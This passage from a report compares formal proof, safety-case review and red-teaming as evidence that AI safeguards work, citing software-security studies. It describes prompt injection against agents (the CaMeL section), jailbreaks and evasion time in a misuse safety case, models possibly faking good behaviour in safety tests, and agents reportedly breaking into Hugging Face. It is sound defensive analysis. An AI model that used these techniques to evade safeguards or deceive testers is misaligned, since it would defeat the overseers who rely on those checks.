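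The study contrasts the absence of protocol bugs in the three verified systems with the many known in mature systems without proofs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that proof should be compared with another technique given the same resources. This is a good objection, because the study shows that proof removed a difficult class of bug, but not that it did so more efficiently than the same number of years spent on testing. The three systems were also research prototypes, so mature verified products might have had fewer bugs in their unproved parts.

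### A wrong proof and a proof of too little

OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting changes to them, appeared in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another. Within three weeks, other researchers had extended the attack to recover the full text of messages.

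The security proof for OCB2 was itself wrong. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) traced the failure to a building block that is secure only under certain conditions. The theorem about the building block was correct, but the proof applied it where OCB2 did not meet those conditions.

The discoverers found the flaw through design review. They were rereading the proof for educational purposes, and first tried to repair the gap because they believed that OCB2 was secure. Their reading exposed a flaw that years of use had not, but other readers had missed it for about 14 years. A computer check of the proof, like the one for seL4, would have forced its author to show that the conditions held at every step. OCB3, the successor, is not open to these attacks. But *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports a smaller flaw in OCB3's proof, also caused by an unstated condition. This flaw can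 destroy both secrecy and protection against forgery when OCB3 is used with unusually short nonces, the numbers that must differ for each message.

KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, is a different kind of failure, in which the proofs were correct but the specification was too narrow. Before Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the attack in 2017, other researchers had proved that when a device and a router agree on an encryption key, the key stays secret and each side is genuine. KRACK violated neither property. It made some devices reinstall a key they were already using, which reset counters that must never repeat and let outsiders decrypt traffic. The proofs did not model how a device puts the key into use.

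To find the problem with WPA2, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the proved properties were enough to keep traffic private. Rechecking the algebra would not have revealed the problem, because algebra can't show whether a specification meets the need it was written for.

### What a certificate of robustness covers

For AI models, the most developed proofs concern small changes to an input. A certified-robustness guarantee states that a classifier will give the same label to every input within a certain distance of a given one. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out a widely used version in 2019, called randomized smoothing. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the winning label has a probability of at least *p* on a noisy copy, with *p* above one half,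 the label cannot change within the radius

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. To measure a change, one squares the change in each pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, the radius is about 0.64, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. An attacker could change one pixel value by up to 0.64 without changing the label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Turning the image slightly would usually change it by far more than the radius, so the certificate would not apply.

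The system has to estimate *p* from samples. The rule of three is valid here because the system draws the noise at random and the attacker cannot influence the draw. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and the radius is about 1.37. With 100,000 copies the radius is about 2.0, so a hundred times as much computing increases it by less than half.

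The certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is right. If the weapons classifier wrongly passes a request, a certificate could guarantee that it also passes every similar one. Certification is harder for text because researchers can certify a classifier against a limited number of added or changed words, but a paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning. A developer could reasonably skip searching for attacks inside the certified set, but the certificate doesn't justify skipping rephrasings outside it.

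### Limiting what an agent may do

A different approach is to assume that the model can be fooled, and to prove or enforce properties of the ordinary software around it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which does this for AI agents that read emails or web pages. These may contain instructions from an attacker, known as a prompt injection, which the agent may follow as if they came from its user.

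Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email them to Priya. CaMeL works in four steps:

1. One model, which sees the user's request but none of the notes, writes a short program with the steps to carry out.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts whatever information the program needs. It cannot send emails or use any other tool.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and records where each piece of information came from and who may see it.
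4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against fixed rules, such as a rule that the notes may go only to people who attended the meeting.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger, the second model may treat it as genuine but cannot add that step to the program. The notes could still corrupt a value the program uses, such as Priya's address if the agent has to look it up there. The rule about recipients is meant to catch this, and its strength does not depend on the second model detecting the attack, so a reviewer can say much more about CaMeL than about refusal training.

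The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works and the rules are right. People have to write those rules, and users who are asked for approval too often may start giving it without reading the requests. CaMeL also does not stop an attacker from making the notes misleading, so an agent that only summarises them can still give the user a false summary. It does not control what the model tells a user who wants something harmful. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that some information may leak through side channels, as with timing in seL4. Design review could therefore replace some testing of whether injected text can trigger forbidden actions, but the rules, the interpreter and the content of answers would still need adversarial testing.

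### Why "does not help a would-be poisoner" is hard to specify

CaMeL's rules can be precise because they concern email addresses and permissions. Developers also want to claim that a chatbot does not help anyone poison another person. One could try to write this as a formula. Let *q*(*a*, *x*) be the chance that person *a* succeeds in a poisoning after receiving answer *x*, and *q*(*a*) the chance without it. The requirement would be that

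*q*(*a*, *x*) − *q*(*a*) ≤ *ε*

for every answer *x* that the chatbot gives and every person *a* in the threat model, where *ε* is the largest increase that society will accept.

This is not a usable specification because nobody can calculate *q*, which depends on what the person already knows, what else they can find and what they do next. A sentence about the dangerous dose of a common medicine helps a nurse prevent an accidental overdose but could also help a poisoner. Several answers that are harmless separately may together help someone cause harm. People also disagree about what *ε* should be and whether information available in any library should count as help.

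As with the stand-in for weapons requests, a developer can prove something about a substitute, but only expert judgement and trials with people can show how well the substitute matches real help.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof much further despite this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

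Part of their case is that no set of trials can cover everything a very capable system might do. They also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Finding a proof can take years, but a small program can check one quickly, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. The world model does not have to be exact and can allow for a range of possibilities, but the certificate must then hold for all of them. The approach is most plausible for systems with a narrow job, such as controlling part of an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and can state what must not happen.

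In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that advocates of formal verification promise too much. Proofs apply to symbols, and for many of the worst harms, nobody has a detailed enough model of the relevant biology or human behaviour to prove anything useful. Even a good model would need accurate data on the current state of the world. Allowing for a wide range of possibilities avoids false precision, but if that range includes everything people might do with an AI's answer, the verifier may be unable to certify any useful system.

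Later work supports part of each position. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on most tasks in one verification language, Dafny, but on only a minority in another, Lean. This is good evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce. But because the models were given the specifications, it is little evidence of whether anybody can write the right ones for a chatbot.

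*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a 2026 article by the company Antithesis, examines the step from specification to code. Raft is a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, and it has a formal specification. Antithesis credits that specification with preventing many bugs, but argues that the finished code is only as sound as the assumptions of its programmers, whether they are people or language models. Antithesis sells automated testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Fonseca and colleagues found much the same pattern. Proving the code itself, as the seL4 team did, would close some of the gap between specification and code, and this should become more common as proofs take less work.

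The critics' objection is therefore strongest where the harm depends on what people do. A proof that every message reaches the weapons classifier needs only a model of the routing code, which AI may soon help write and check. To prove that no answer helps a poisoner, the verifier would need a world model that predicts how people will use what they read, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim to have one.

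## Safety cases and expert review of them

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for thinking a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, so that other people can check each step. A developer can make this argument even when nobody can prove that a safeguard works. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable systems should be able to provide such an explanation. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and its record there is mixed. The question for this report is whether a well-reviewed argument can replace attacks on a safeguard, or only organise the results of attacks that somebody still has to carry out.

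### A safety case for an imaginary developer

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote out a full argument that a made-up company could use to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. Without safeguards, the assistant would give real help to someone attempting large-scale harm. The safeguards are refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. The company also retrains its models every 24 hours on any jailbreaks found.

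The main claim rests on three others:

- The assistant can add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- Risk along that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the company follows its procedures.
- The company will keep the safeguards in place.

Most of the work supports the claim about risk along that route. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A paid red team then tries to get them answered, and the company records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long it takes. Bans would interrupt the search, so the company instead tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity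 checks.

From these results the company estimates *E*(*r*), the time a user must spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a novice who spends time *t* succeeds with an unsafeguarded assistant, and let *Q* be the number of requests the novice makes per day. The chance of success with safeguards, *g*, then satisfies

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*).

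In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *g*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, and *f* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The company subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant did not exist, and compares the difference with its threshold.

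The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 novices a year each spend 100 days on a hacking attempt that would cause £10 million of damage if it succeeded. Without the assistant, each has a 5 per cent chance of success. With an unsafeguarded assistant, the chance rises from zero by 0.1 percentage points a day, reaching 10 per cent after 100 days. Expected damage is £10 million a year without the assistant and £20 million with the unsafeguarded one. If the red team finds that each day of useful help requires 0.6 days of evading the safeguards, each novice gets only 62.5 days of useful help in the 100. The chance of success is then 6.25 per cent, and the assistant adds £2.5 million a year to expected damage. If the company's threshold for added damage is £3 million a year, it can release the assistant.

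Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that takes two days to set up. The novice then has 98 useful days, and the assistant adds £9.6 million. The safety case's logic hasn't changed, and the reviewers who approved it were right about that logic. The evasion time has changed, and people can only measure it by attacking the safeguards. But the result is just as sensitive to numbers that no red team can supply, such as how many novices try each year. If 200 try instead of 20, the assistant adds £25 million even when every safeguard works as measured.

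A careful reader can also find faults that an attacker never would. The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for harm without the assistant uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, which would make the added harm negative. A company that copied this formula into a spreadsheet would approve almost anything, though the error is evidently a slip, since their definitions include the right curve.

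### Which premises come from attacks

| Premise | Evidence offered | Result of an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm matters | Experts' reading of tests of the model's capabilities | No |
| The test requests resemble what novices would ask | Expert judgement | No |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Comparison of the two, with expert judgement | No |
| The red team is more capable than individual novices | Its hiring, pay and access | No |
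| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasoning about motives, and earlier experiments | No |
| Evading the safeguards takes a certain time | The red team's results | Yes |
| Getting banned costs a certain time | A separate red team, adjusted for illegal methods | Partly |
| The calculation errs on the side of caution | Expert judgement | No |
| Estimated risk is below the threshold | Calculation from the other premises | Depends on attacks |
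| The company fixes problems within a month | Its written procedures | No |
| The safeguards stay in place | Its written procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | No |

Most of these premises do not come from attacks, so a reviewer has plenty to assess. But without the red team's results, the calculation would have no figure for how well the safeguards work. A reviewer could guess one from the design documents, and the argument would look just as complete.

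The premise about the model's behaviour in tests is also dated. Clymer and colleagues support it partly with the claim that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That claim was about the models of early 2025, and Seth and Sankarapu's objection about hidden objectives applies directly to it. A company using the argument today would need new evidence.

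Clymer and colleagues present an argument that a company must keep up to date after release. Their imaginary company keeps the red team working for months at a time after release and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. They also warn that their risk model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious inputs would help, but Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

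### Developers' own accounts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a process in which the developer first writes a detailed argument that its safeguards reduce the risk of misuse enough. The developer then identifies the assumptions on which the argument depends and has people try to break them, which Google DeepMind calls stress testing. For example, if the argument assumes that refusal training resists jailbreaks, a red team looks for new jailbreaks.

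The red team can therefore use the argument to decide what to attack, which is a reason to write it before testing starts. Shah and colleagues also note that a failed attack proves little if real attackers will try much harder. To compensate, they suggest telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or weakening the safeguards for the test. The chat service in the earlier example could let its testers attack a classifier that refuses only messages scoring above 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the testers still fail, the normal setting has some margin. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

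They say red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but concede that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The calculation in Clymer and colleagues' example is one attempt to relate the two.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The proposal concerns training, where the possible attacker is the model itself. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

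OpenAI's training guidelines rely heavily on adversarial testing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends repeatedly red-teaming the sandboxes and surrounding infrastructure with versions of the model saved during training. It also recommends attacking every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. Other measures include monitoring that can automatically pause a training run, records the model cannot alter, and checks on whether models recognise when they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use.

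By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or break out of their isolation. The company says its decisions may go to its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both groups are part of OpenAI's own governance, so neither is an independent reviewer.

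None of these developers proposes to replace adversarial testing of its safeguards with a safety case. They may still do too little of that testing, and all three accounts describe intentions more than results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Outside experts have started reviewing real arguments of this kind. Most of these arguments have concerned whether a model might itself cause harm, not whether safeguards stop human misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later face.

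METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in 2025. The reviewers saw an unredacted draft and Anthropic's internal review, received written answers and interviewed staff. They agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR revised its review. The reviewers acknowledged that they had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

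METR (2026) next did a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of another internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also had its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and preliminary results from unreleased tests. It reviewed a version dated February 11, 2026, and a revision dated March 3, and published its findings on March 12. A month is short for a second round of review, though METR already knew the subject.

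Another METR review shows more about what argument alone can do. In a section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its May review of that section, METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to judge on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, changed its assessment. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

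The reviewers found a gap in the argument, and other evidence had to fill it. This shows that experts with unusually good access may accept a developer's conclusion for reasons the developer did not give. A regulator who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low would learn little about the quality of Anthropic's argument. The review did not test whether review can replace attacks on safeguards, since METR's measurements mostly concern what models can do.

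METR has also begun to combine the two methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with four companies, includes findings from a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic alongside information the company supplied. The companies had no right to approve publication. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Later in 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data to study how quickly the company was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it free access to their models.

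Such reviews are still optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### What developers have promised to show

A reviewer cannot judge whether risk is below a threshold until the developer defines the threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no way to measure whether the company had crossed them.

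Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk treatment, which covers the choice of safeguards and continued checks that they work, was 21 per cent. These scores measure companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not match practice and that scoring involves judgement, so a company's low score does not mean its safeguards are weak. But most of these companies would have struggled to write even the main claim of Clymer and colleagues' example from their own policies, because the claim requires a number that the policies lack.

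If every company adopted the strongest commitment that any of the twelve has made on each criterion, their scores would rise considerably, to 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that seven companies did not mention internal audit, a basic way to check whether a company does what its documents describe.

### A safety case that experts had accepted

The best-known failure of a reviewed safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had earlier drawn up a safety case for the fleet. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had accepted it, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

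Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the serious danger of escaped fuel reaching a very hot pipe, the likely cause of the fire. BAE Systems had left many hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and people treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

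Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who know the aircraft do more of the work. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for danger.

This is a fair defence of careful review, but it helps a regulator less than it seems to, because careless and careful safety cases can carry the same signatures. METR's questions and published disagreements are better evidence of care than QinetiQ's endorsement was.

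### Confirmation bias and bad reasoning

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who must show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Even honest experts are prone to this confirmation bias. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that advocates of safety cases had produced very little evidence that the method works.

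Her criticism fits some parts of Clymer and colleagues' example better than others. The company pays its red team well for breaking the safeguards and gives it no shares or other incentive to fail. It pays nobody to show that the threat-model experts are wrong, although the argument depends on their judgement at many points. A company could reduce this imbalance by paying a second group to find routes to harm that the experts missed.

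Defenders reply that a good safety case includes the search for faults. In their Assurance 2.0 method, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask safety case writers to record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. Regulators and outside reviewers can add more. Google DeepMind's stress tests go further by turning doubts into attacks. These methods answer Leveson well when somebody has thought of the right doubt, but they don't help with a weakness nobody has imagined, which an attacker may find by trying things.

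Studies of real safety arguments have also found plain mistakes in reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues, includes examples such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Frontier Model Forum also lists. A defender of safety cases can fairly reply that a bad argument may still have a true conclusion, and that the mistakes were found because the engineers had written down their reasoning. An unstated argument may be worse and give a reviewer nothing to correct.

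In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed that the methods they examined for calculating how much confidence a reviewed argument deserves could give implausible results. They wanted the methods validated further before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Converting a review into an equivalent number of hours of attack therefore still requires guesswork.

### When argument can save some attacks

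The clearest case is what Shah and colleagues call an inability argument. If a model cannot help with a harm, its developer has no need to attack the safeguards against that harm. For example, a small translation model that knows almost no chemistry does not need a weapons classifier. The developer still has to test what the model can do, and somebody should try hard to draw out its abilities, because a weak test will understate them. The argument also stops applying when a more capable model replaces the old one. Clymer and colleagues start from the case where a developer can no longer make this argument.

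A safety case can also show where old results still apply. In their example, the company needs to test each set of identity checks only once, and may find the evidence it needs in existing studies. If it releases a new model behind the same checks, a reviewer can confirm that nothing relevant has changed and let the red team spend its time on the new model's refusals.

An argument can sometimes support postponing red-team attacks until after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that, with their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold. A company that can restrict access within one month would therefore have time to act. The argument relies on the fact that a novice in their scenario needs weeks or months to do serious damage. They say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests would be enough to cause such damage,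 and they leave fast-developing harms as an open problem. The approach also assumes that the company will learn about the jailbreak promptly, which is why their red team keeps working after release.

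## Studies that count what review and attack each find

Researchers can find out how much reviewers and attackers each miss by having both groups work on the same system and comparing the flaws they find. The experiments described in most detail so far used ordinary software, not AI safeguards, and most were small. But they produced counts, which anyone would need to estimate how many hours of attack a review is equivalent to.

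### How much reviewers find by themselves

STRIDE, a popular design review method from Microsoft, has an analyst draw a diagram of how data moves between a system's users, programs and data stores. Each part is open to some of six kinds of threat, such as impersonation, tampering or leaks. For each kind, the analyst works through a checklist of specific threats and writes up those they judge relevant.

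Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* measured how well 57 master's students in computer science could identify threats using the technique. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of three to five students analysed all or part of an online newspaper-publishing system. Two of the researchers decided which threats from the technique's checklists applied, and marked each team's report against them. On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were real, but the team found only 36 per cent of those that applied. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and permission controls, and averaged 76 and 31 per cent.

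The share of threats each team found varied widely, from 8 out of 60 to 53 out of 55 for the team with the smallest diagram. Five of the first ten teams found a quarter or less. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to how complete the review is.

Professionals might do better, though these students had more training than the two hours that most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received, and they were graded on the work. The marking is a bigger problem for comparing review with attack. The researchers took their list of threats from the same checklists the students used, so a threat missing from the checklists could not count as missed. Attackers might also never manage to exploit some of the listed threats. The 36 per cent is therefore the share of a known list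 that the teams found, and the share of real attacks they would have foreseen could be higher or lower.

Adding reviewers should help. If each team independently had a 36 per cent chance of spotting any given threat, two teams would together find 59 per cent of threats and five teams 89 per cent. Real teams would probably find fewer, because some threats are harder to spot than others. But in the two categories with the most misses, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept overlooking, which suggests that different teams miss different things.

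How reviewers organise their work can also affect which threats they find. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who began by considering risk found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. If a developer reports only the total number of threats found, the second technique could look better.

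Experimenters can get a more reliable count of the flaws in a program by planting them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked hired developers to find vulnerable code in a web application called Anchor CMS, whose flaws the researchers already knew. The result is consistent with later studies of professional code review, in which developers recognised certain kinds of security flaw but were not very effective overall. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the exact success rate would not apply to other software.

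Studies of everyday practice show how reviewers really work, but the total number of flaws is unknown. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, examined the security weaknesses that reviewers raise when they check changes to a program. The study could not count flaws that nobody noticed, because reviewers left no comments about them.

### The same website, reviewed and attacked

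To learn whether review can replace attack, researchers also need to know which flaws each method finds. Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* compared the two methods on nine versions of the same website, each built in 30 hours by a professional team for a 2007 programming contest. Finifter read the code of all nine versions, about 21,000 lines, in 26 hours. He and Wagner then ran Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that attacks a running website without seeing its code, and checked by hand every flaw it reported.

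One version had no protection against cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. That version accounted for 33 of the 91 flaws, so it makes sense to calculate the overlap with and without it.

| | All nine versions | Without the unprotected version |
|---|---|---|
| Found by review only | 52 | 40 |
| Found by the scanner only | 20 | 17 |
| Found by both | 19 | 1 |
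| Total | 91 | 58 |
| Scanner's finds that review also caught | 19 of 39 (49%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Review's finds that the scanner also caught | 19 of 71 (27%) | 1 of 41 (2%) |

Review found far more flaws than the scanner, but it caught only half of what the scanner found, and almost none of it in eight of the nine versions. In seven versions, the scanner found at least one flaw that review had missed, so relying on review alone would have left those flaws in place. Using only the scanner would have been worse, because review found at least one flaw in every version that the scanner missed.

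The two methods are good at finding different kinds of flaws. Sixteen of the flaws that only the review caught were weaknesses affecting a whole version, such as storing passwords insecurely. A reader of the code can spot these at once, but an outside attacker may see no sign of them. Review also did better on flaws that let people get around logins or permissions. The scanner did better on flaws where a website mishandles a single piece of malicious input. A programmer may guard against these in most places and miss one.

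Finifter and Wagner also examined why the review missed 20 flaws:

- For eight of them, Finifter had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same version, so he evidently knew what to look for and overlooked it.
- Another eight were in framework code, the ready-made software on which the teams had built their websites, and he had not reviewed that code.
- For the last four, he had found nothing similar in that version and may have lacked the necessary knowledge.

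A second reviewer might have reduced the first group, and a wider review might have reduced the second. The missed framework flaws also resemble the bugs around formally verified systems, which were mostly in code the proof did not cover. A developer who wants to use a review to justify a narrower attack should therefore first ask what the reviewer did not read.

Both methods differ somewhat from the options a regulator would be choosing between. Finifter wrote a working exploit for every flaw he suspected, so his review was more hands-on than most design reviews. The scanner ran automated attacks, and a skilled, inventive person would probably have found more flaws that the review had missed. The comparison also used only one reviewer and one scanner, and its counts give trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight.

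The overlap can also be used to estimate how many flaws both methods missed, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The scanner found 19 of the review's 71 flaws, or 27 per cent. If it also found 27 per cent of all the flaws that existed, its 39 finds imply a total of 71 × 39 ÷ 19 ≈ 146, about 55 of which neither method found. Leaving out the unprotected version changes the total to 41 × 18 ÷ 1 = 738, so the result depends heavily on whether that version is included. The calculation also assumes that a flaw found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. These two methods clearly specialise in different flaws, which makes the estimate too high. The small overlap supports only the conclusion that both methods may have missed many flaws.

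### More techniques and a larger system

The website had a few thousand lines of code in each version, and real products can be a thousand times larger. Austin and Williams moved closer to real conditions in 2011, when they tried four techniques on two medical-records systems of roughly 280,000 and 470,000 lines. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with nearly four million lines. They used the same four techniques:

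- Systematic manual testing, in which people write attacks in advance from a list of security requirements and then carry them out.
- Exploratory manual testing, in which people make up attacks as they go.
- Automated attack tools, which work without seeing the code.
- Automated code scanners, which search the code for suspicious patterns without running it.

The code scanners found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testing, the technique closest to adversarial evaluation, found more severe ones. Each technique found vulnerabilities that the other three missed. If the team had used only the code scanners, it would have missed some of the worst vulnerabilities. This again suggests that a count is a poor guide to which techniques a developer can drop.

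None of the four techniques was expert design review. The code scanners come closest because they work from the code, but they only match patterns and cannot assess whether the specification makes sense. The study is therefore stronger evidence for keeping human attackers than for what human reviewers add. It also covered only one system, and some of the data came from student assignments.

Elder and colleagues found that, even on such a large system, the manual techniques produced about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated ones, or more. The whole comparison took four graduate students a combined 11 months of full-time and 20 months of part-time work, plus the help of a large class. The amount of work such studies require may be one reason good overlap figures are scarce.

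In her later dissertation, *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts*, Elder (2024) reports that using more techniques can improve results, but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline sufficient. They may be right for much ordinary software. A developer may reasonably accept a few undiscovered flaws in a newspaper website, but not in a safeguard against weapons instructions.

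All these experiments relied on people or older automated tools. AI reviewers could change the counts considerably. Sixteen of the 20 flaws that Finifter missed were in code he had not read or resembled flaws he had already found, and an AI model could read all the code several times at little extra cost. But developers can also use AI models to attack, so attacks might also find more flaws that review misses. Showing that an AI reviewer finds more flaws than a person would not settle whether it can replace attackers. Experimenters would also have to run a strong attack on the same system and publish how many flaws both found.

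The website results are most relevant to the ordinary code around an AI model. For example, the routing code for a weapons classifier can have the same kinds of flaws as a website. They are much less relevant to the classifier's learned weights.

### Sixty-nine designs open to attack

A cryptography competition provides a larger sample and a much longer period of attack. In 2017, NIST, the US standards agency, published 69 methods that specialists had proposed for encrypting or signing messages. The methods were meant to resist quantum computers, and anyone could try to break them. The designers had strong reasons to check their own work before submitting it, so the later breaks give some idea of what expert designers miss.

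Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the breaks known by November 2023. He counted a design as broken if someone had publicly shown that breaking its smallest proposed version takes less work than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher. If it was unclear how much work an attack took, he treated the design as unbroken. In 20 of the 33 cases, someone had demonstrated the attack or it needed almost no computation. The other 13 rest on estimates of the work required.

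| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

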